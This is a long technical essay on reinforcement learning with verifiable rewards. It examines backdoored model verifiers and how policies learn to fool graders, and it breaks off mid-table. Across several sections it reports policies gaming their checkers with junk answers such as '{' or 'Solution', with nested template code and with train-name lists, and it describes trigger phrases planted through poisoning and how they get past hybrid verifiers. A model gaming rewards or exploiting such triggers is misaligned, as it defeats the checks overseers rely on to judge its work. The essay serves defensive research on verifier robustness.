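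The trusted steps rarely removed the trigger. In most of these runs, the policy still came to include it in almost every response, and the altered checker's false-positive rate rose to 1. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, which both checkers accepted. The correct checker didn't penalise the trigger word, so the trusted steps didn't discourage its use.

When every response contains the trigger, the backdoored verifier accepts them all, and the policy learns nothing from the steps it scores. All further learning comes from the trusted steps. With one trusted step in ten, the laboratory would waste about nine-tenths of its training computation, although the finished model might look sound. If the laboratory later continued training with the backdoored verifier alone, the policy would receive full reward for every response from the start.

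The trusted checker supplies outside knowledge of correctness, which Moya and colleagues prove is missing from the ordinary training record. It has to be independent of the altered verifier, because a second copy of that verifier, or another model fine-tuned from the same backdoored weights, might accept the same trigger. An independent checker was easy to get in these experiments because a program could compute the right answer. People usually turn to a model-based verifier when no such program exists, so using a trusted checker on even one step in ten could be expensive.

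### One wrong answer accepted everywhere

An attacker also chooses how widely a trigger works. For example, the phrase "as required" could make the verifier accept wrong answers to every question or only to chemistry questions. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated the effect of this choice by varying how many questions shared a flaw while keeping the verifier's overall error rate the same.

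The experiment uses a task small enough to calculate the policy's probability of every possible answer. It has 64 multiplication questions, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and the possible answers are the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. For each question, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one particular wrong one. At one extreme, the accepted wrong answer is the same for all 64 questions, and at the other, it is different for every question. The false-positive rate is the same in both cases because the verifier accepts one of the 99 wrong answers to each question.

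The policy was a transformer with only 101,706 parameters. Li and colleagues first trained it to occasionally give the wrong answers that the verifier accepted, so it wouldn't have to discover them. They then measured the hack fraction, the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over the questions. Reinforcement learning lowered it from 0.128 to 0.025 when each question had its own accepted wrong answer, but raised it to an average of 0.160 when all questions shared one. The policy's accuracy after training was 97.4 per cent in the first case and 84.0 per cent in the second.

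The ten seeds behind the second average varied widely, with final hack fractions from 0.02 to 0.56 and a median slightly below the starting value. The contrast was much clearer with GRPO, where the hack fraction fell by 0.103 when the accepted wrong answers were all different and rose by 0.663 when they were all the same.

The explanation is that all the questions train the same parameters. An update that rewards the answer "97" on one question makes the model somewhat more likely to give "97" on others. If those other questions also accept "97", they reinforce it further. If they reject it, they push it back down. With several simplifying assumptions, Li and colleagues show that the accepted wrong answer gains on the correct one at a rate whose main term is

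κ p (u − V)

Here u is the share of questions on which the verifier accepts the wrong answer, V is the policy's current rate of accepted answers, and p is the probability of the wrong answer. The constant κ is positive and measures how strongly an update on one question carries over to another. If the verifier accepts the wrong answer on half the questions, this term pushes p up while V is below 0.5 and down once V is above 0.5. If the verifier accepts it on every question, u is 1 and the term pushes p up until the verifier accepts everything the policy writes.

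A trigger meant to work on every question has an advantage over one confined to a single topic, because a wrong answer containing it earns reward whatever the topic. With a trigger that works only in chemistry, the policy would also try the phrase in physics and algebra, where a wrong answer containing it would earn nothing. A large model could probably learn to use the phrase only in chemistry, but a universal trigger doesn't require it to make that distinction. However, a universal trigger is easier to discover, because anyone who tests the phrase on any question may find it.

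To check that shared parameters were responsible, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the transformer on each question. The number of questions sharing the wrong answer then made almost no difference. Even when the same wrong answer was accepted for every question, the copies reached 95.9 per cent accuracy.

They also compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted one wrong answer shared by all the questions and 64 separate wrong answers. One repair removed the shared answer, and the other removed the separate ones. Both eliminated the same number of accepted errors, so an audit that counted errors would not distinguish them. After training, removing the shared answer gave higher accuracy than removing the separate ones, by 8 percentage points at one learning rate and by 38 at a higher one. In both cases, the verifier's reward was at least 0.973, so the reward curve would not have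 shown which repair had worked.

Li and colleagues also explain that, at the exact optimum of training with a KL penalty, all accepted answers to a question keep the relative odds they had before training. If the untrained policy gives the correct answer 10 per cent of the time and a wrong answer with the trigger 0.1 per cent of the time, the optimum keeps the ratio at 100 to one. On a question that the policy can never answer correctly, however, the triggered answers may be the only ones accepted, and the optimum then favours them. The penalty can also preserve errors that training would otherwise have removed. When each question had its own accepted wrong answer, a strong penalty cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

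Extending the results from this task to a phrase like "as required" is an inference, because a shared flaw here was one complete wrong answer, while a trigger phrase can accompany many answers, right or wrong. Li and colleagues also measured other influences between questions that were about as large as the one in their formula, and a high enough learning rate amplified even the wrong answers accepted on a single question. Still, the comparison gives an auditor a reason to look first for errors that a verifier makes in the same way on many questions.

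### A backdoored policy from an unaltered verifier

Tampering with rewards is an old way to plant a backdoor in reinforcement learning. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes an earlier attack, TrojDRL, that combined altered rewards with training samples containing the trigger. In a more recent attack, described in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), the attacker supplies the simulated environment in which a robot trains and plants a backdoor without changing or even observing the rewards.

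*Backdoors in RLVR* reports a comparable result for language models. Its attack uses poisoned prompts and also leaves the verifier unchanged. With less than 2 per cent of the data poisoned, the trained models performed as well as usual on ordinary tasks, but their performance on safety tests fell by an average of 73 per cent when a prompt contained the trigger. The attack worked on models of several sizes, and its effects extended to a wide range of unsafe behaviours.

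In *Backdoors in RLVR*, the trigger is in the prompt, so the trained model behaves normally until someone supplies it, and an accuracy test on ordinary questions would not detect the problem. Egashira and colleagues' runs differ because the policy wrote the trigger itself, and the accuracy lost in their plateaus and collapses would show up in any test with a correct checker.

A policy can acquire a backdoor even when the verifier is intact, because checking the final answer doesn't assess the rest of the response. A laboratory could remove the risk of a trigger in the verifier's weights by replacing a suspicious verifier with a carefully inspected program, but training on questions from an unchecked source would still expose it to this attack.

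## What happened when unmodified verifiers were used in training

Policies have also learned to fool verifiers that nobody had tampered with. Researchers have often discovered the flaws in these verifiers only after the policy began to exploit them, whereas in an experiment with a coded trigger, they choose the flaw and know what to look for.

### The case for a second opinion

Huang and colleagues tested the same verifiers on fixed answers and in training, so their results show how well tests on fixed answers predict what happens in training. They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four maths datasets and had GPT-4o label each right or wrong. Two people checked a sample of 1,000 of GPT-4o's labels, including some for science questions, and agreed with nearly all of them.

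A verifier's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. On answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, three popular rule-based verifiers each had a precision of about 99 per cent or more. Average recall was 86 per cent for the simplest, which mostly matches strings, and 93 per cent for math-verify, the library that Xin audited. On the hardest of the four datasets, their recall fell to 78 and 88 per cent respectively. On WebInstruct-Verified, the science and finance questions that Ma and colleagues collected, math-verify accepted only 47 per cent of the correct answers. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers are awkward to write.

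To recover some of these answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which math-verify grades first and a language model rechecks only the answers it rejects. They used GRPO to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with no special training as a verifier, raised the policy's average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. Training took 25.7 per cent longer, but the policy trained with rules alone still scored lower when given more computation.

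The comparison was repeated on a second maths dataset and on WebInstruct-Verified. The maths columns give the average over the six benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint, and the last column gives the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Verifier used in training | DeepscaleR (maths) | Skywork-OR1 (maths) | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
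| math-verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| math-verify, then an untuned 1.5B model | 57.3 | Not tried | Not tried |
| math-verify, then General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| math-verify, then a fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

### A more accurate verifier that failed

The last row is surprising because its verifier was better than the untuned 1.5B model by ordinary standards. Huang and colleagues made it by fine-tuning that model on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers that math-verify had rejected, which are the only ones a hybrid passes to its second verifier, fine-tuning raised precision from 68 to 73 per cent and recall from 49 to 62 per cent.

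In training on DeepscaleR, the verifier seemed to work for about 450 steps, and then the reward rose sharply. Huang and colleagues approximated an oracle reward by having GPT-4o regrade the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The oracle reward diverged from the training reward at about the same step and had fallen steeply by the end of the run. The score of 55.6 in the table does not reflect this drop because it comes from the best checkpoint. The rewards diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and at about step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified, where the gap reached roughly 0.2. The policy trained on WebInstruct-Verified finished slightly below the untrained model.

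Most of the answers that fooled the verifier were single symbols or long strings of gibberish. In one case, the question was a simple sum with the reference answer 0.3, and the policy answered "{". In its written reasoning, the verifier treated this as {0.3}, the set containing only 0.3, and concluded that it was equivalent to the reference answer. The verifier apparently took the missing number from the reference answer, which it should have used to catch the mistake. In another case, the verifier copied out a long string of random characters, broke off its reasoning and judged the string equivalent to 2039191.

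Math-verify would have given these answers no reward. It rejected them, and the language model overturned the rejection, as the hybrid's design allows.

The problem started so late that a 400-step trial run would not have revealed it. If each step used one batch of 8,192 responses, the verifier had graded about 3.7 million responses by step 450.

### Responses with no answer in them

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports a simpler failure with a much larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general chat model that compared each response with a reference answer. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only phrases that normally introduce a solution, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting.

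Zhao and colleagues then tested how common this weakness was. They paired each of about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks with ten responses that contain no answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. The responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six openers such as "Solution", three of them in languages other than English. The table gives the average acceptance rate over the ten responses, and the last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any benchmark.

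| Judge | GSM8K (easy maths) | MATH | AIME (hard maths) | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 66.2 | 76.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 51.4 | 62.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 20.2 | 53.6 |
| o1 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 37.3 |
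| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 87.0 |
| Tencent's 7B verifier | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

These models are old by late 2026 standards. The Claude version dates from May 2025, and Zhao and colleagues accessed the two OpenAI models through an API version dated January 2025. The figures don't measure how current commercial models would behave, but published RLVR projects have used open models and small verifiers like those in the table.

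The rates explain the collapse. On MATH, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the single word "Solution" for 88.6 per cent of the questions. A policy that solves fewer problems than that would earn more reward by writing "Solution" every time, which is also much easier to learn than solving the problems.

General-Verifier's average acceptance rate on AIME was 14.7 per cent, but it accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0 per cent of those questions. Its own training pipeline penalises responses with no extractable answer, so a policy could exploit the phrase there only by putting it where the final answer belongs. The policy that answered "{" put that character in the same place when trained with a different verifier.

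### How well junk answers predict trouble

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test after seeing their verifier fail. They wrote 13 kinds of junk answer, including the two the policy had discovered, and tried one of each kind on 471 questions. In the table, "prefixes" are claims such as "Based on my training data, this is definitely correct", and "explanations" are empty statements that the writer has checked the answer. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of junk answers accepted.

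| Verifier | Symbols | Gibberish | Prefixes | Explanations | Average of 13 kinds | Fooled in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 1.5B model | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 25.5 | 12.3 | No |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 29.5 | 10.6 | 35.0 | 27.6 | 18.8 | Yes |
| General-Verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 28.5 | 7.7 | No |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 | Not tried |

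The four verifiers used in training fall in a sensible order by average, but the details fit less well. The untuned model accepted gibberish about twice as often as the fine-tuned one, yet no policy exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to find its weaknesses, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a policy trained from the same base model on the same questions found the fine-tuned verifier's weaknesses. Chance may have played a part, since Huang and colleagues describe only one run for each verifier and dataset. Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure suggests that the policy may also have happened to write the right kind of junk more often in one run than in the other.

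The test also seems to understate what a policy can gain. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5 per cent of the symbol answers. In another run on the same questions, a policy earned an oracle reward of about 0.52 at step 450, so answering with randomly chosen symbols would have earned less than trying to solve the questions. But a policy doesn't choose at random. It may have settled on the symbols that worked best, or used them mainly on questions it couldn't solve. The highest acceptance rate is therefore more informative to an auditor than the average.

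xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without written reasoning, accepted almost no junk and also held up in training. Huang and colleagues used it as the second opinion in a hybrid for 550 steps. At the seven checkpoints they report, the training reward never exceeded the oracle reward by as much as 0.004. The policy's score on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9 to 21.7 per cent, which matches or beats the other runs on DeepscaleR. This is one run, and it ended only 100 steps after the point at which the fine-tuned verifier had failed.

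### The prompt changes the result

The two studies disagree about Qwen2.5-72B. Huang and colleagues found that it accepted 0.4 per cent of symbol answers, while Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a single colon as the answer to 49 to 91 per cent of questions, depending on the benchmark.

The prompts probably account for much of this. Huang and colleagues gave general-purpose models only the reference and the answer, and told them to reject nonsense such as a random string. The prompt that Zhao and colleagues used also included the question. When they removed the question, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7 to 2.8 per cent on MATH, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent on NaturalReasoning. The verifier also needs the question when equivalence depends on it.

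Compared with the untuned 1.5B model, some of the fine-tuned model's extra weakness may come from the prompt it was given rather than from the fine-tuning. In the tests on fixed answers, Huang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the question and left out the instruction about nonsense.

The studies also found different effects of model size. In tests by Huang and colleagues, larger general-purpose models were mostly harder to fool, although versions specialised for maths remained weak. Zhao and colleagues found the best balance in Qwen models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with more false positives at 32 and 72 billion. Their smallest model, at 0.5 billion, accepted the least junk, but its verdicts on real answers barely agreed with people's.

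Huang and colleagues offer two reasons why xVerify was so robust. A verifier that writes out its reasoning gives an attacker more text to influence, and training on a plain correct-or-incorrect decision may teach a model to ignore superficial features. The results for the large chat models count against the first reason as a general rule. Zhao and colleagues told those models to answer only YES or NO, and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted 66.8 per cent of the junk overall. Having it reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered that rate to 50.9 per cent, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent. A short verdict doesn't make a judge robust by itself, so xVerify's training data is a more likely explanation. Model size doesn't explain the robustness, since the 0.5-billion-parameter version did just as well.

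To predict how a verifier will behave in training, a laboratory should therefore test it with the exact prompt and output format that the training run will use.

### Teaching a verifier to reject openers

Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM, the last row in the table of judges, to fix the problem. They added 20,000 new examples to the 160,000 graded answers used to train the Tencent verifier. To make the new examples, they asked GPT-4o-mini to solve problems step by step and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually just restates the task. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong answers and made sure none matched the ten test responses.

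The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1 per cent of the test responses overall. It graded ordinary answers about as well as before, with 94.5 per cent accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of answer verifiers, compared with 95.0 per cent for the Tencent verifier. On a harder version of the benchmark, its accuracy was 84.4 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for the Tencent verifier.

The 20,000 new examples account for only part of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B, the base model for both verifiers, accepted 12.6 per cent of the junk responses, and fine-tuning on the original 160,000 examples had already reduced this to 1.1 per cent. The new examples had their largest effect on the worst case, which fell from 11.5 to 2.9 per cent. Fine-tuning made this model much harder to fool, whereas the 1.5B model became easier to fool after its fine-tuning. The difference is presumably due to the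 examples, the prompts or both.

The improvement carried over to junk that Master-RM had not seen, including single punctuation marks, but none of this junk contains an answer. A response that ends in "π/3, as required" does contain one, and nothing in the added examples would teach a model to distrust that phrase. Still, a developer who fine-tuned a backdoored verifier on these examples might weaken the backdoor by accident, as further training on clean data did for one of the poisoned judges described earlier.

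### An exploit built up in stages

The policies that wrote "{" and "Solution" exploited a verifier by writing less than usual, but a case from Meta shows that a policy can also learn a more elaborate exploit. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI agent does tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as sending emails and changing calendar entries. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference list. A program checks details that must match exactly, such as which email is being answered, and a language model judges free text.

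When Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the language model and made it accept them. One task was to find the person with whom the user had the most calendar events. The agent's reply introduced its findings, then gave a long series of nested template commands without naming anybody. The exploit appeared in search tasks, where the agent's only recorded action is its final message. The exact checks therefore had little to check, and success depended largely on the language model's judgment of that message.

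The team stopped the exploit by adding a message-style check to every task. On 450 human-labelled sets of agent actions, the verifier had a precision of 99 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for a language model judging all the actions by itself. Froger and colleagues don't report how often the exploit occurred or how many steps it took to develop, so the case is useful mainly as an example of what can happen.

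The code grew gradually. If slightly confusing text sometimes fools a judge, and more confusing text fools it more often, training can reinforce each small step until the policy writes something it would almost never have written at the start. A planted trigger may not offer such a path. If a verifier accepts only the exact phrase "as required", then "as needed" gets no reward, so training doesn't push the policy toward the trigger. However, fine-tuning doesn't always produce such a precise rule, and a backdoor that also responds weakly to similar phrases would be easier for a policy to find.

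### Programs under the same pressure

Policies have exploited programmatic graders as well. The clearest demonstration is in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), which uses logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to state a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A simple checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if it gives the correct label for every train.

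A list that only labels each train ("train0 is eastbound, train1 is eastbound") also passes this checker, although it contains no general rule. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the simple checker and one with a stricter version that first renames all the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't.

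In the run that used the simple checker, its reward and the reward the stricter checker would have given rose together until about step 250. After that, the simple checker's reward kept rising while the stricter checker's levelled off, and by the end of the run they differed by about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the run that used the stricter checker, the gap stayed close to zero. These are single runs on one type of puzzle, but only the checker differed between them.

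Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 such puzzles. GPT-5 Nano gave a list instead of a rule on 368 of them, GPT-5 Mini with high reasoning effort on 83, and GPT-5 on 4. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, such as by saying that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars. The models not trained with RLVR never did this. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR, but this somewhat overstates the evidence, because two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR never did it either, and they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

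Weak unit tests had a milder effect in Zhang's experiment. They inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but made almost no difference on new tasks. Some of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. In the main set of runs, Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the stricter tests would have failed, and about 48 per cent had verified bugs. The share was 45 per cent for a second model family and 63 per cent for a third.

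Yet the policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. Doubling the length of training did not make the wrong programs more common, and untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs. In the largest group of errors Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different and none showed signs of cheating. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the model would have made anyway.

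Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment suggests why this case turned out differently. A list of train names passes the simple checker on every puzzle, and a lone "{" can pass a weak verifier on many unrelated questions, so each success makes the policy more likely to use the trick on other problems. A gap in one programming task's tests lets a wrong program pass only that task. A stronger policy might still learn a general way to pass weak tests.

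The flaw in the train puzzles was as damaging as many flaws in model-based verifiers, but much easier to repair. Once Helff and colleagues understood it, they could block the trick entirely by renaming a few objects. By contrast, retraining Master-RM took 20,000 examples, and it still accepted a few junk responses on one benchmark.

### Why a planted phrase is a different problem

The natural exploits were close to what the policies already wrote, and many different openers and symbols worked, so a policy could discover the weakness by stumbling on any of them. A secret trigger may be harder to find, because an attacker can plant a single unusual phrase. The late failures at steps 200 to 450 show only that long training can uncover a weakness that many phrases or symbols exploit, and they give no reason to expect that it would uncover one that depends on a single, well-hidden phrase.

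If the policy did find a planted phrase, the reward for using it would be at least as strong as for a natural exploit. The best natural exploits worked on roughly 90 per cent of questions, and an attacker would aim for more. The collapse into openers was easy to see because the responses shrank to a few words. A planted phrase such as "as required" can come at the end of a normal-looking solution, so the responses would keep their usual length and appearance.

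xVerify's good record needs care for a similar reason. It shows that the verifier has few accidental weaknesses of the kinds tested, not that an attacker couldn't give it a new one. The guard model that Tong and colleagues poisoned also had to make a two-way decision, and it learned a trigger with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Master-RM points the same way. Its added examples changed its verdicts on one narrow class of responses and left its benchmark scores almost the same. An attacker wants just such a change, but with the labels reversed, so that the verifier learns to accept a narrow class of responses that it ought to reject.

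## What combining rules and models preserves

A program that grades alongside a backdoored model protects training only if it can overrule the model's acceptances. Most published hybrids instead let the model overrule the program's rejections.

Suppose the policy answers "π/3, as required" to the two-angle problem. The rule compares π/3 with π/4 and rejects the answer. A hybrid that consults the model only after a rejection then passes the answer to the model, which accepts it because of the trigger. A sound rule rejects every wrong answer, so every wrong answer reaches the model, and the backdoor works as often as it would if the model graded alone. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a hybrid, math-verify likewise rejected the lone "{" and the model then accepted it.

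### Either accepts, or both must accept

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, a rule accepts 86 per cent of correct answers and no wrong ones. A backdoored model accepts the same share of correct answers, but also 95 per cent of wrong answers that contain the trigger. Their errors are independent, so the model is equally likely to reject a correct answer whether or not the rule rejects it. The model's figures are invented, but the rule's are close to those that Huang and colleagues measured for their simplest rule-based verifier.

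Suppose two verifiers each reject 14 per cent of correct answers, independently of each other. If one acceptance is enough, a correct answer fails only when both reject it, about 2 per cent of the time (0.14 × 0.14). If both must accept, a correct answer passes about 74 per cent of the time (0.86 × 0.86).

| Who decides | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers with the trigger accepted |
|---|---|---|
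| Rule alone | 86% | 0% |
| Model alone | 86% | 95% |
| Either accepts | 98% | 95% |
| Both must accept | 74% | 0% |

Requiring both the rule and the model to accept an answer blocks the backdoor, but using the rule alone also blocks it and accepts more correct answers. If the rule accepts no wrong answers, the model's veto can only remove correct ones. The veto helps only if the rule accepts some wrong answers, and an answer containing the trigger would bypass it.

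Independence is a doubtful assumption, because both checkers may reject a correct answer that is oddly written. If the two always rejected the same correct answers, both combinations would accept 86 per cent. If they never rejected the same ones, the combination would accept 100 per cent when either checker could accept and 72 per cent when both had to. Among correct answers that math-verify had rejected, Huang and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted 86 per cent on average, whereas the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted 49 per cent. The 98 per cent in the table is therefore realistic with a good verifier and optimistic with a weak one. The zero for "both must accept" requires only that the rule be sound, not that the checkers be independent.

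Requiring both the rules and the model to accept an answer means rejecting more correct answers when they are hard to check. On 750 responses to such maths questions, Tao and colleagues found that the best rule-based checker accepted 68.4 per cent of correct answers and no wrong ones, while the model-based General-Verifier accepted 49.5 per cent of correct answers. If their errors were independent, both would accept only about 34 per cent of correct answers.

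A policy could still learn the trigger when both the rule and the model must accept an answer. If the trigger also makes the model accept 95 per cent of correct answers, adding it to a correct answer raises the chance of a reward from 74 to 82 per cent. Using the trigger does no harm while the rule is in place, but a policy with this habit would get full reward for wrong answers in any later run without the rule. Egashira and colleagues saw a similar habit persist when they alternated a faulty checker with a correct one.

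### A second look at rejected answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) show why a laboratory might accept the risk of letting a model overrule rejections. They collected 226,000 responses that Prime Verifier, a popular rule-based tool, had rejected, and had two language models regrade them. Both models judged 38.5 per cent of the responses correct. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the reference answer or the response.

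They then fine-tuned the small model TinyV to re-examine Prime Verifier's rejections. It takes the question, the reference answer and the boxed answer, and outputs "True" or "False". They trained policies on 5,000 questions for which Prime Verifier had rejected correct answers, so the conditions favoured TinyV. Adding TinyV raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8 to 54.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2 to 60.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training steps took about 6 per cent longer.

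Much of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, Xu and colleagues' own set of 250 questions with awkward answers. Scores there rose from 58.6 to 68.7 in one comparison and from 62.7 to 69.1 in the other. Changes on the other three benchmarks were smaller, and Prime Verifier did better in two of the six comparisons.

A trigger planted in TinyV would remain fully effective because no later check can overrule the model's acceptance. TinyV is also prompted to look for correct answers that a rule has wrongly rejected, which may make it more likely to accept. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's false-positive rate, so it is unknown how well its ordinary false positives would hide a trigger.

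The training questions were hard, which would also help an attacker. In a similar run early in training, Prime Verifier rejected all eight answers to about half the questions, and the regrading models found no correct answer to about 35 per cent. If one of the eight answers to such a question contained the trigger, it would be the only one accepted and would get the largest possible advantage, +2.65. Xu and colleagues did not test a planted trigger.

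### Scores confined to bands

Tao and colleagues' hybrid, HERO, gives the model less power, because the model only ranks responses that have the same verdict from the rule. The reward model, which sees no reference answer, gives each response a score s, and HERO rescales it as follows:

reward if rejected = −α + 2α · (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min + ε)

reward if accepted = (1 − β) + 2β · (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min + ε)

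Here s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores among responses with the same verdict from the rule. For questions with easily checked answers, Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05. Rejected responses then receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so no score from the reward model can lift a rejected response above an accepted one.

These bands limit a trigger's effect when the group contains an accepted answer. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, one wrong answer contains the trigger and has the highest score among the rejected answers, and the other five share the lowest score. Under HERO, the triggered answer gets an advantage of about −0.39, compared with −0.58 under a sound binary verifier and +1.29 under a rule-first hybrid. HERO therefore still pushes the policy away from the wrong answer, but less strongly than a sound verifier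 would.

When the rule rejects all eight, the bands give much less protection. The triggered response earns 0.05 and the others −0.05. This difference is small, but standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also small, so the triggered response's advantage is again +2.65. Dr. GRPO, the variant that omits this division, would give an advantage of only 0.0875, a tenth of what it would give with a backdoored binary verifier. Narrow bands are therefore an effective safeguard only if the training algorithm preserves the size of the rewards.

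HERO can also reward a trigger on easy questions. It ranks the responses even when all eight are correct, so a correct answer with the trigger could get an advantage of up to +2.65. The policy could learn the trigger phrase on these questions while still answering correctly, then use it on harder ones.

HERO works well when the reward model has no backdoor. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 questions with easily checked answers. On four benchmarks that also have easily checked answers, HERO scored 62.0, compared with 58.3 for the rule alone and 56.4 for the reward model alone. On two benchmarks with answers that are hard to check, HERO scored 66.3, the rule 57.1 and the reward model 54.6. A weighted average of the two signals did worse than HERO at all three weights they tried.

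Tao and colleagues found that ranking the rejected responses mattered more than ranking the accepted ones. On hard-to-check answers, ranking the rejected responses raised the score from 62.2 to 68.4. If a laboratory stopped ranking them in order to block a backdoor trigger, it would therefore lose much of the benefit.

Tao and colleagues watched a policy exploit the reward model's natural weaknesses, though they did not plant a trigger. When the reward model alone graded hard-to-check questions, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from about 75 per cent at step 50 to below 20 per cent at step 100 and nearly zero by step 150. HERO's benchmark scores show no such collapse, but neither do the scores they report for the reward model alone, which presumably come from earlier checkpoints. The scores are therefore weak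 evidence that the bands would keep working in a long run.

### A model consulted only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) restricts the model's role further. If the rule accepts some responses to a question and rejects others, the rule alone sets the advantages. If it accepts all of them, the reward produces no update. The method uses a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, only when the rule rejects all of the responses.

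VeriGate credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the same response. It then subtracts the average credit over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation. Every token in a step gets the resulting advantage, so different parts of one response can be reinforced by different amounts.

Restricting the model in this way prevented a natural exploit. Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the process model's scores alone, multiplied together for each response, and it averaged 10.0 per cent on six maths benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO with a rule averaged 24.8 per cent. Using the multiplied scores only when every answer failed raised the average to 26.7 per cent, and the full VeriGate method reached 27.8 per cent. VeriGate therefore gained 3.0 points over ordinary GRPO with this model, and it gained 1.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter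 one. The paper's headline improvement of about 20 per cent appears to average the relative gains on each benchmark, one of which was 84 per cent.

The model still has plenty of influence, because the rule often rejects every response to a question. Before training, this happened for 42–46 per cent of questions in the MATH dataset and 79–83 per cent in DAPO-MATH, a harder one. One pass of ordinary GRPO training lowered these shares only slightly, to 39–40 per cent and about 78 per cent. A backdoored process model would control the updates for most questions in a dataset like DAPO-MATH.

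Suppose there are eight wrong responses of four steps each, and only one step in one response contains the trigger. The process model gives that step 1 and every other step 0. If the trigger is in the last step, all four steps of that response receive a credit of 1, and every token in the response gets an advantage of +2.65. If the trigger is in the first step, only that step receives the credit, but its advantage is about +5.57. An attacker might therefore prefer a trigger phrase that opens a solution.

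Agrawal and colleagues prove that a habit can't earn an advantage if it raises or rescales every step's credit on a question in the same way. This rules out some kinds of reward hacking, but a trigger that appears in one response out of eight raises only that response's credit, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem would apply once the trigger raised every step's credit equally, but by then the policy would already have learned it. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a process model's biases can still affect training on questions where every answer fails, and they did not test a planted trigger.

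The next table gives the advantage of one wrong response that contains the trigger under each design. The values are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments, and assume a sound rule and the standard GRPO division. For VeriGate, the trigger is in the last step.

| Design | No other answer correct | Two others correct | All seven others correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model re-examines rejections, as in TinyV | +2.65 | +1.29 | 0 |
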